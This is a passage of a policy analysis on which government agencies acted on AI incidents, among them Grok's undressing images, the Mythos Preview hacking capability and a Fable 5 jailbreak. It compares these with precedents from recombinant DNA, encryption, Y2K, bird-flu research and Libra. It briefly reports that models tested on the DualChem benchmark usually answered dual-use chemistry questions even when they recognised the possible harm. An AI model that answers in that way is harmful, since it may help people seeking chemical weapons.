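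British online-safety law only partly covered the images on Grok's own website. The Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content apply to material that users share with each other or find through a search service. In February Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because a private exchange between one person and a chatbot generally falls outside those rules. It could only check whether the service kept children away from pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, could investigate more broadly because people's photographs are personal data. On 3 February it opened an investigation into X and xAI that covers how xAI developed Grok and whether it built in suitable safeguards.

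The European Commission opened its case on 26 January. According to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, the legal question is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of its service, as Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it. If the Commission agrees, a large platform that builds an AI model into its service could no longer leave it out of its risk reports.

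These cases have moved slowly since January. Ofcom tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that had let some unverified users see pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) listed the case as open in mid-October, with no provisional finding against X. The Commission had reached no decision by 3 December. Its case against Meta over scam advertisements gives an idea of the usual pace. The Commission opened that case in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings only in December 2026, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

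Regulators are delayed partly because they have to learn what the product does. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that "until we got into the investigation, we did not know" how Grok undressed people (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Ofcom can compel companies to answer its questions. X, Meta and TikTok challenged its demands for data on content moderation in court as too burdensome, and lost (Law360, *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*). But Ofcom usually asks after people have complained, while testing bodies such as AISI sometimes see a model before release.

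In the Grok cases, unlike the other two, the legal ground was close to what had alarmed the public, but it covered only part of the problem. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images of themselves online at the time. The rest appeared in other ways, such as on pages that placed a link to an undressing app beside their biography. Most of this harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU, and the DSA's strictest duties don't apply to these sites. Neither the DSA nor the GDPR sets a fixed deadline for removing such images, while newer British and American rules require removal within 48 hours. The FTC enforces the American rule. In December 2026 the EU's AI Act also began to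 ban AI tools made for undressing people.

### Software flaws and Mythos

These regulators have no direct power over the hacking ability that made Mythos Preview alarming, because a model can find a flaw in a web browser without using anyone's personal data, deceiving a customer or producing an illegal image. A privacy authority could ask whether Anthropic had lawfully collected the personal data in the model's training material, but Anthropic could correct any violation without making the model worse at hacking. British online-safety law has a similar gap for biology. If a chatbot privately gave someone instructions for making a pathogen, the illegal-content duties would usually not apply, for the same reason that they don't apply to a private image.

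The FTC could perhaps go further. If a developer falsely claimed that its safeguards blocked hacking requests, the FTC could charge it with deception, though the developer might settle by correcting the claim. The FTC could also argue that releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards was unfair to the people whose data criminals would steal with it. It would have to show that consumers could not avoid the harm and that the model's benefits did not outweigh it, which would be difficult for a model that also helps companies fix their software. The FTC's recent record makes such a case less likely. In 2024 it ordered Rytr to stop selling an AI tool that could write fake product reviews, but it cancelled the order in December 2025 as part of the Trump administration's effort to remove obstacles to AI.

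The FTC and the privacy authorities have more power over the companies that attackers target. The GDPR requires anyone who holds personal data to protect it with security appropriate to the risk, and to report most breaches within 72 hours. In January 2022, after researchers found a serious flaw in the widely used program Log4j, the FTC warned companies that it might take legal action if they failed to patch it and exposed consumers' data. The FTC could issue a similar warning about flaws that models find. An online shop that took a month to install a patch might then have trouble defending the delay, but the warning would not affect who could use the model.

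It is unclear whether any of these regulators questioned Anthropic about Mythos Preview or its successors. Privacy and consumer regulators had few grounds to act on Mythos Preview, because only vetted organisations could use it. Fable 5 was on sale to the public, so they could have investigated how it handled users' data. Italy might even have blocked it for three months, given enough evidence of an urgent privacy problem, but someone in another country could still have used it to attack an Italian hospital.

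## What decides which agency takes the lead

Italy's privacy authority could block two chatbots within days because it had a suitable power and did not need a minister's approval. In Washington, several agencies had some claim to handle Mythos Preview. The Treasury took the lead, while CAISI, which had been testing models longer than any of the others, had a minor role.

### Five factors

An agency is more likely to lead if people expect the harm to fall in its field. Bank supervisors, for example, are more likely to lead when the capability offers a new way to break into banks. It also helps if the agency's officials already talk to the developer or to the organisations at risk, and if it has a legal power it can use within days. Technical staff should matter too, because somebody has to judge whether the alarm is justified. It may also matter whether the president or prime minister trusts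 the head of the agency.

The American evidence suggests that these factors matter at different times. Channels largely determine which agency hears about a problem first, and legal powers determine which agency can give an order. Political standing has the most influence over which agency gets lasting responsibility. Technical staff have mattered less than one might expect.

### How Amazon's finding reached the Treasury

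*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about the Fable 5 jailbreak before the government knew of it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled for another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other developers' models.

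A finding about a model's safeguards might more naturally have gone to CAISI, which had a testing agreement with Anthropic, or to CISA, which handles software flaws. But Bessent had briefed the banks in April, and Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* explains that he was already close to the Mythos rollout because large banks planned to use the model. Jassy's call was probably not decisive by itself. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

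Bessent could not give Anthropic orders, but during one call he told Dario Amodei that he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) cites. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The deadline therefore came several hours before the Commerce Department's letter, which may explain why accounts differ on how much time the company had.

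The Commerce Department could move quickly partly because officials already had export controls in mind. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Anthropic released Fable 5. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to get access to Mythos, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications firm soon after the government asked.

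This background makes it less surprising that BIS acted ten days after an executive order that did not mention it. The Brennan Center points out that the order's tests could not yet have been ready, whereas BIS had a power it could use immediately. The head of BIS later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global reported, but a call can prompt a decision that officials then justify on other grounds.

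### The contest over who tests models

The Commerce Department had done less well in the spring, when officials were deciding who should test new models before release. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes three groups. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to do the testing because Mythos could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily with a centre run by intelligence agencies, and that other countries would see its safety tests as a weapon. Aides close to the industry thought any regulation might slow American developers.

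The National Cyber Director proposed an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, accepts that the intelligence agencies know a lot about cybersecurity but argues against giving them all of the evaluation work. Developers also worry that models could help people make biological and chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality.

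CAISI was losing influence during these weeks. Its new director, Collin Burns, held the job for four days. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the position. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* says that White House officials had objected to his ties to Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) adds that unnamed officials said they had not been told of his appointment. Then, days after CAISI announced its May testing agreements, its staff were told to remove the announcement from the website and, according to The Next Web, were not given a reason.

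The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May would have given CAISI a formal mandate, The Next Web reports. It would also have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, according to CyberScoop. David Sacks stopped the order by telephoning the President, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). Sacks had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March and ran no agency. The Brennan Center says he dropped his opposition once the review period had been cut to 30 days. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes that concern about Mythos had changed the administration's general approach very little.

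Opponents of regulation thus won on how strict the procedure would be, and the security agencies did well on who would run it. NIST, CAISI's parent body, got only a consulting role.

### Why CAISI was only consulted

If experience of testing models had decided which agency took the lead, CAISI would have been the obvious choice. It already had testing agreements with five leading developers. It also led a testing group that, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, brought in experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

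The kind of danger partly explains which agency leads. The order dealt with hacking, and the NSA has more cyber specialists and can more easily keep tests secret. But that does not explain why the Treasury got a leading role and CAISI did not. The Brennan Center says the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide response. Horizon wrote in June that few people would have predicted the Treasury's role six months earlier, and it found little public information about which Treasury offices would do the work.

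Political standing explains the choice better. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had met with Anthropic, and Bessent had pressed for faster action since April. CAISI had lost one director over his links to a company in dispute with the administration, and no statute guaranteed its position. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which had proposed moving evaluations to the intelligence agencies, reportedly led much of the order's drafting. Most of this evidence comes from unnamed officials with a stake in the outcome, so it is uncertain how much each reason mattered.

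CAISI did not regain its earlier position. In late June Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). Axios reported that Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months. By November the centre, renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

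The centre kept some technical work. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISSI. The government had chosen chemistry as the subject. The questions could serve useful or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models tested usually answered even when they recognised the possible harm.

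In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to every model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold for covered frontier models and applies it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It recommends that government-funded research centres check the assessments.

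On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that reports to the President and Wiles (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its joint head and lists the Treasury and defence secretaries among its members. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal government's responsibilities. The intelligence agencies did not get the evaluation centre proposed in May, but their director now coordinates the wider policy.

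### Seven cases compared

The scores below are rough judgements, based on public evidence, about the agency that acted first or most visibly. "Power" means a legal power over the developer or its product that the agency could use within days.

| Case | Who acted | Field | Channel | Power | Technical staff | Political standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Italy's privacy authority | Partial | Weak | Strong | Unclear | Not relevant: independent |
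| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Italy's privacy authority | Weak | Weak | Strong | Unclear | Not relevant: independent |
| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Governments of Indonesia and Malaysia | Strong | Unclear | Strong | Unclear | Strong |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Partial | Strong, to banks | Weak | Weak at the Treasury | Strong |
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June 2026 | BIS | Partial | Strong, through CAISI | Strong | Partial, through CAISI | Partial |
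| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Two White House offices | Strong | Strong | Weak | Partial | Strong |
| Encryption findings, autumn 2026 | NSA | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Unclear |

Legal power separates the cases most clearly. The four agencies or governments with a legal power they could quickly use over the product imposed a ban or a licence requirement, and the other three relied on briefings and requests. This pattern is partly true by definition, but it helps identify in advance which of the many worried agencies can impose restrictions.

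An agency's power to compel a developer is a poor guide to whether the developer will cooperate. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the request of two offices that could not have ordered it to, and three developers paused cryptography research for the NSA. They may have cooperated partly because of pressure from elsewhere in government. The day after the Commerce letter, Axios quoted an official saying that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

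The field of harm most often predicts the wrong agency. It would not have predicted a privacy authority when DeepSeek released R1. In April 2026, someone using this factor alone would have expected CISA or the NSA to lead on software flaws and would have missed the Treasury. Existing channels would have predicted the Treasury's part in April but not Italy's orders, because the Italian authority had no established relationship with either developer and needed only that Italians were using the product.

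Political standing fits the American cases well, but it is hard to measure independently because observers infer Bessent's influence partly from the role it is supposed to explain. Political standing also has little bearing on regulators that the law protects from ministers. With only seven cases, and factors chosen after the events, the comparison is more useful for listing the agencies likely to lead in the next shock than for predicting which one will.

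### A sudden advance in biology

No government has yet faced a comparable shock in biology, so the following example is inference. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, expects one soon, according to Horizon. Sceptics reply that biology requires much more work in the physical world than hacking, which limits how suddenly a model can change what people can do.

Suppose an American developer releases a model to the public, and a week later two respected laboratories report that it can guide a person with basic training through making a dangerous virus. Several US bodies have powers they could use.

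| Body | Power | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Health and agriculture departments | Registration and inspection of laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents | Those laboratories |
| NIH and other research funders | Conditions on grants, including where researchers buy synthetic DNA | Researchers who take federal money |
| BIS | Licences for exports of listed pathogens, genetic material, equipment and technical knowledge | Exporters, possibly including the developer |
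| Health department, with its disease-control and drug agencies | Emergency declarations, quarantine, emergency approval of vaccines and tests | Patients, travellers, hospitals and drug companies |
| FBI and Justice Department | Prosecution, and court orders against people preparing a biological weapon | People with a harmful purpose |

A biological risk would fall within the health department's field. The department also has good channels to hospitals and laboratories, but CAISSI has the agreements with developers. Technical knowledge is spread more widely. The Energy Department's national laboratories have classified facilities and experts on biological weapons, and Horizon notes that the President's science adviser suggested in 2025 that the department could evaluate such risks. The Treasury would have a weaker claim than it had over Mythos, because banks would be no more exposed than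 anyone else. Political standing might favour the members of Clayton's task force, but the two reports of its launch name no health official among them.

Only BIS has a fast power that might bind the developer, so it would probably act first against the model, while the health department prepared vaccines and hospitals. BIS would have a better legal argument than it had in June. Section 744.4 of its regulations covers exports that risk contributing to biological weapons anywhere in the world, so BIS would not need to claim that Russian or Chinese military intelligence was about to get the model. Section 744.6 restricts Americans' support for such weapons, including services, so BIS might be able to use it to answer the objection that using a model remotely is not an export. An order covering millions of students and doctors would still stretch both rules, since almost none of those people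 would be making a weapon.

The health department could not easily fill the gap. During the Covid-19 pandemic its disease-control agency used a 1944 quarantine law to stop landlords from evicting tenants. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) the Supreme Court blocked the ban, reasoning that the law's examples, such as fumigation and the destruction of infected animals, limited the agency to similar measures. Switching off a chatbot would be at least as far from those examples as banning evictions. The department could act faster on the pathogen itself, once officials knew which virus to restrict. In November 2021 it added certain laboratory-made combinations of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses to the select-agent list through a rule that took effect immediately.

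Government orders would leave much of the danger in place. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in June, but a developer that could might keep serving Americans, and no agency has a clear power to stop that. Export rules would generally not apply to a model whose weights the developer had published, and no agency could take back instructions that a user had already saved.

The supply of synthetic DNA is another weak point. A 2024 federal framework told government-funded researchers to buy it only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Trump ordered a revision in May 2025. At that time, no federal law required every company to screen. Conditions on research grants would not affect a person who paid for DNA with their own money and worked in a private laboratory on a virus missing from the list. The FBI could arrest that person for trying to make a weapon,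 but only after identifying them.

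## Precedents: recombinant DNA, encryption, the year 2000 bug, bird-flu research and Libra

The US government has used grant conditions to control risky biology since 1976, but these conditions have always left much privately funded research uncovered. Officials relied on them because no agency had a power written for the problem. Agencies also started with powers meant for other purposes in four later technology scares, over encryption software, the year 2000 bug, a laboratory-made flu virus and Facebook's planned currency. All five cases are old enough to compare what became of those powers.

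### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Many of them put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some worried they might accidentally create an infectious germ. Scientists raised the problem at a conference in June 1973, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on safety measures for other experiments.

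The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned those measures into guidelines and issued them on 23 June 1976, three years after the first warning. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and set safety conditions for others. NIH could cut off funding to a scientist who ignored them, but it could not fine anyone or close a laboratory. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, the first version bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies then agreed to require the same of researchers they funded, but the guidelines still did not bind industry.

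Over the following winter, officials and lawyers from the regulatory agencies looked for an existing law that would cover everyone else. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson (1977), told a Senate subcommittee in *Summary Statement on Recombinant DNA Technology* that they had closely examined four statutes, on workplace safety, toxic substances, the transport of hazardous materials and public health. They concluded that no law or combination of laws would clearly cover all uses of the technique. The public-health provision was section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, the 1944 quarantine law that the government used to ban evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Supreme Court ruled against that ban, which suggests that the lawyers of the 1970s were right to be cautious.

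The agencies therefore asked Congress for a new law that would require licenses for laboratories and registration of every project. It would cover any "production or use" of recombinant DNA, so nobody would have to decide where research ended and manufacturing began. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. Two major bills got through committee, but neither chamber voted on any of the dozen. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the proposed penalties alarmed scientists, who appealed to Congress, where enthusiasm for a law then faded. A 1980 bill that would only have required privately funded laboratories to notify the government of their work also failed.

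Accounts differ on whether agencies forced industry to follow the recombinant DNA guidelines without a new law. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their powers to compel private laboratories to follow them. Johnson wrote in 1982 that most companies had chosen to comply. Her account is probably more reliable, since she wrote it at the time and Fredrickson claimed only that the agencies' existing powers had been "helpful in exploring an alternative to a new law".

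Unlike NIH, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, could act under the general authority to protect public health, which American states hold and partly pass on to their cities. Harvard University was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, and on 7 July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on certain experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported. The pause lasted six months, according to Cambridge Day (2026). Seven residents with no experience of biology research, including a nun who worked as a nurse, met twice a week for four months to hear both sides. They recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines, with some additions.

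The council agreed unanimously in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever paid for them, with fines of $200 a day and a power to close laboratories. In 1981 the city extended its rules to commercial manufacturing. Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws. The rules did not keep companies away from Cambridge, although Fredrickson had feared that local rules would obstruct research. The genetic engineering company Biogen opened a site there in 1983, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city.

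NIH loosened its guidelines as experiments continued without causing harm. In July 1981 it exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used, and by the mid-1980s nearly 90% of recombinant DNA experiments were exempt, according to the National Academies. Two prominent scientists had proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary, but NIH kept them mandatory for institutions it funded. They are still in force, though NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* invited comments until October 2026 on a draft that would replace them.

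### Encryption

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. US intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign communications, and officials feared that strong encryption would make this much harder.

No statute restricted the use of encryption inside the United States, but the Arms Export Control Act let the State Department control exports of military equipment, and the department counted almost all encryption as military. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the Act didn't require officials to consider whether foreigners could already get the same product elsewhere, and that courts could not review decisions to put products on the munitions list. In 1993 federal investigators began investigating whether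 Zimmermann had illegally exported PGP. People outside the country could get the program throughout the investigation, which prosecutors closed in January 1996 without charging him.

The same rules affected academic research. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had designed partly to make a political point. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that is hard to reverse, and Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system from such a function. The department answered that he needed a licence to export his paper, source code and even his instructions in English. After Bernstein sued, the department dropped its claim that the paper needed a licence.

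A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. At the end of that year, President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which issued its own licensing rules, so Bernstein had to add Commerce to his lawsuit. He won again in August 1997, but the judge suspended her order while the government appealed.

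In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for Bernstein. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) reasons that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating the code's function, not its expression, but the court replied that speech is still protected when it also has a function. The court then found that the licensing rules let officials refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, set no time limit for a decision once an application went to the President, and gave applicants no appeal to a court. It left open whether object code deserves the same protection, which would matter to a developer using the ruling to defend the release of model weights.

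The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, in January 2000, the Commerce Department exempted publicly available source code from licensing, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Bernstein could therefore publish, but a judge dismissed the remaining claims in 2003 and he never got a final ruling. In April 2000, another appeals court held in an Ohio case that the First Amendment protects source code.

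Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuits. Software companies complained that the controls helped foreign competitors, which already sold strong encryption. From late 1996 the Clinton administration let companies export products with 56-bit keys, which were stronger than the usual limit, if they promised to develop a "key recovery" system within two years. Key recovery lets someone other than the user, such as the police, unlock messages. The government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In 2000 it allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a technical review, except in seven countries. Bills in Congress would have required further relaxation but did not pass.

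For much of this period, export controls relied on presidents' emergency economic powers. Congressional Research Service (2005) explains that the statute behind the Commerce Department's rules first expired in 1989 and Congress renewed it only for short periods. When it lapsed, presidents used those powers to keep the licensing system running. Congress passed a lasting replacement in 2018, and the Commerce Department used it for the 2026 letter to Anthropic.

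### The year 2000 bug

Programmers had known about the year 2000 bug long before it worried governments. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year and could read 2000 as 1900, so a bank's computer might miscalculate interest or reject a valid card. Officials were surprised by how much software needed repair. Most financial regulators began actively working on the problem in June 1996, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Congress's auditors at the GAO found in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* that regulators had started late, and questioned whether every regulator had enough technical staff.

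Once they started, bank supervisors had a great advantage over NIH and the State Department, because they could already examine every institution they supervised. The Office of Thrift Supervision (1999), which supervised savings institutions, carried out more than 3,700 year 2000 examinations between June 1997 and March 1999. Its staff spent almost 100,000 hours on them in 1998 alone. Supervisors issued their first public order over the bug in November 1997, against a small banking group in Georgia. In October 1998 they published minimum standards under a general law on bank safety. The standards took effect immediately, although the public could comment until 14 December (OCC, 1998).

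Many thrifts and credit unions paid outside companies to run their computer systems. Other banking agencies could examine such companies under a 1962 law, but the Office of Thrift Supervision told Congress that it had no explicit power to do so. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) also lacked this power. It persuaded ten large suppliers, which together served 55% of federally insured credit unions, to let it review their work, according to NCUA (1998). Asking a few large companies for consent quickly covered more than half of these credit unions, but it did not reach the rest, and a supplier with serious problems had good reason to refuse.

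Congress dealt with this gap quickly. A House committee held a hearing on 5 February 1998, and Clinton signed the law 43 days later. The other banking agencies supported the bill, which gave the thrift supervisor and the NCUA powers that similar regulators already had. The thrift supervisor's power had no end date, but the NCUA's expired on 31 December 2001, according to its *National Credit Union Administration 1998 Legislative Update* (1998). Credit unions continued to depend on outside technology after that date, but the NCUA has lacked the power ever since.

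Banks had only minor failures when the year 2000 began. It is hard to know how much the examinations contributed, because some countries that spent far less on repairs also had few problems. Bank supervisors also could not inspect the telephone and electricity companies that every bank relied on, though other regulators and the companies themselves worked on those systems.

### Bird-flu research

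The H5N1 bird-flu virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. At a conference in Malta in September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. A group at the University of Wisconsin had done similar work, and NIH had funded both projects.

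In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to omit details that would help others repeat the experiments. The panel could not order them to. The following month researchers voluntarily began a pause in this kind of work that was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and new information, the panel voted unanimously to support publishing the Wisconsin study in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's in full.

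The debate in the United States surprised the Dutch government, according to a presentation published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021). Its officials looked for a way to control publication and settled on an export licence, which the presentation says they saw as "the only instrument available". EU law controls exports of dangerous pathogens and of technical information about them, although it exempts basic scientific research. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported that on 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that Fouchier needed a permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the EU. That would include sending it to *Science*, which has its headquarters in Washington.

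Fouchier first said he would publish without an export licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) says he could have faced up to six years in prison for doing so. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, then went to court to establish that he had never needed one. A Dutch court ruled for the government in September 2013, which meant that similar studies would also need a licence. In mid-2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling without deciding whether a scientific paper was an export. It held that the lower court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had already applied for and received his licence.

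The licence requirement applied to sending information out of the EU, so it could not stop Fouchier from making another dangerous virus in Rotterdam. American policy focused more on the experiments, and again worked through funding. From 2014 to 2017 the US government paused new funding for some research that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) reports that the government issued its strictest policy so far in July 2026, replacing rules from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The policy bans federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous in specified ways. Institutions that take federal money for life sciences must also report similar projects funded by others, and violators can lose eligibility for that money for up to five years.

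The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is much broader than the 1976 guidelines but has the same gap, because it only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. Its first footnote says that officials would need further legislation to stop all such research nationwide. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) had told officials to propose a law within 180 days to fill any gaps in their authority. The 2026 policy also generally allows purely computational research, including the use of software to design new organisms, and leaves a group of agencies to monitor how AI is changing biology.

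### Libra

On 18 June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency backed by bank deposits and government debt in several major currencies. Facebook had more than two billion users, so central banks had to consider that a private currency might become widely used within a few years. An association in Geneva with 28 founding members, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, was supposed to launch it in 2020.

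Maxine Waters, who chaired the US House financial services committee, asked Facebook to halt the project that same day. In July the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, told her committee that Libra could not go ahead until Facebook dealt with serious concerns about privacy, money laundering and financial stability. In September the French finance minister said his country would not allow Libra to develop in Europe. None of them pointed to a law that clearly banned it. US rules on banks, securities and money transfers each covered some part of the plan, and Switzerland could require a licence for the payment system, but no authority had a mandate for a global private currency.

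Pressure on Facebook's partners was more effective. In October two Democratic senators wrote to the heads of the payment companies Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that companies that joined Libra could expect regulators to look harder at all their payment business. The letter resembled the threat that a New York regulator allegedly made to insurers of the National Rifle Association, except that senators cannot open investigations of banks themselves. All three left within days, and seven of the 28 founding members had gone by the association's first formal meeting on 14 October.

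The association replaced its plan for a single global currency with one centred on digital versions of existing currencies, and changed the name to Diem. In 2021 it gave up its application for a Swiss licence and planned to issue a digital dollar through Silvergate, a Californian bank that the Federal Reserve supervised. This gave the Federal Reserve direct influence over the project, because it could object to the bank's part in it. In January 2022 the association sold its technology to Silvergate for about $182 million. Diem's chief executive said regulators had responded well to the design, but that talks with them had made it clear the project could not proceed. No agency had publicly refused permission, so the association had no decision to challenge.

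Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Regulators had stopped the company with the most users from issuing one, but other issuers needed much less cooperation from American banks and card companies. By October 2021 the largest stablecoins were worth more than $127 billion, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, according to a US government working group. The next month the group asked Congress for a law on stablecoins.

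The EU proposed rules in September 2020, with Libra very much in mind, and adopted them in 2023. Congress passed the GENIUS Act in July 2025, three and a half years after Diem ended. The Act requires licensed issuers to hold safe assets worth at least as much as their coins. It also partly settles the question Facebook raised, by allowing a public company whose main business is not finance to issue a stablecoin only if the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC all agree.

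### How the borrowed powers ended

| Case | Time taken to act | Borrowed power | Who or what it missed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Three years from the first warning to the NIH guidelines | Conditions on research grants | Industry | Became permanent, with most experiments exempt |
| Encryption | About two years from PGP's release to the investigation | Arms-export law | Software that was already abroad | Lost several rulings; remained in a much weaker form |
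| Year 2000 bug | Supervisors started about three and a half years before the deadline | Bank examinations | Suppliers to thrifts and credit unions | A statute filled the gap; the power over credit unions' suppliers lapsed |
| Bird-flu research | Three months to the US panel's request; seven to the Dutch licence | Official advice and an export licence | The experiments themselves | Dutch courts left the legal question open; US funding rules grew stricter |
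| Libra | Same day to the first call for a halt; 31 months to the sale | Supervision of banks and payment companies | Other stablecoin issuers | Gave way to a statute in 2025 |

The NIH guidelines and encryption controls both lasted partly because agencies could loosen them without asking Congress. If NIH had kept its 1976 restrictions on ordinary experiments, scientists would have had more reason to fight the whole system. Exporters of common encryption products likewise had less to gain from another lawsuit after the controls were loosened in 2000. Borrowed authority may last longer when an agency gives up the parts that affect the most people. The credit union supervisor could not keep its power this way because Congress had set an end date for it.

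Courts had less influence than their rulings suggest. The Commerce Department eased its encryption rules before Bernstein got a final decision, and the Dutch case ended because Fouchier had a licence, which left the question about publishing unsettled. Both governments avoided a lasting defeat by giving Bernstein and Fouchier most of what they wanted. The suit over the 2026 Commerce letter could end similarly. Litigation can still change policy, because officials may back down to avoid a ruling that would limit them in future.

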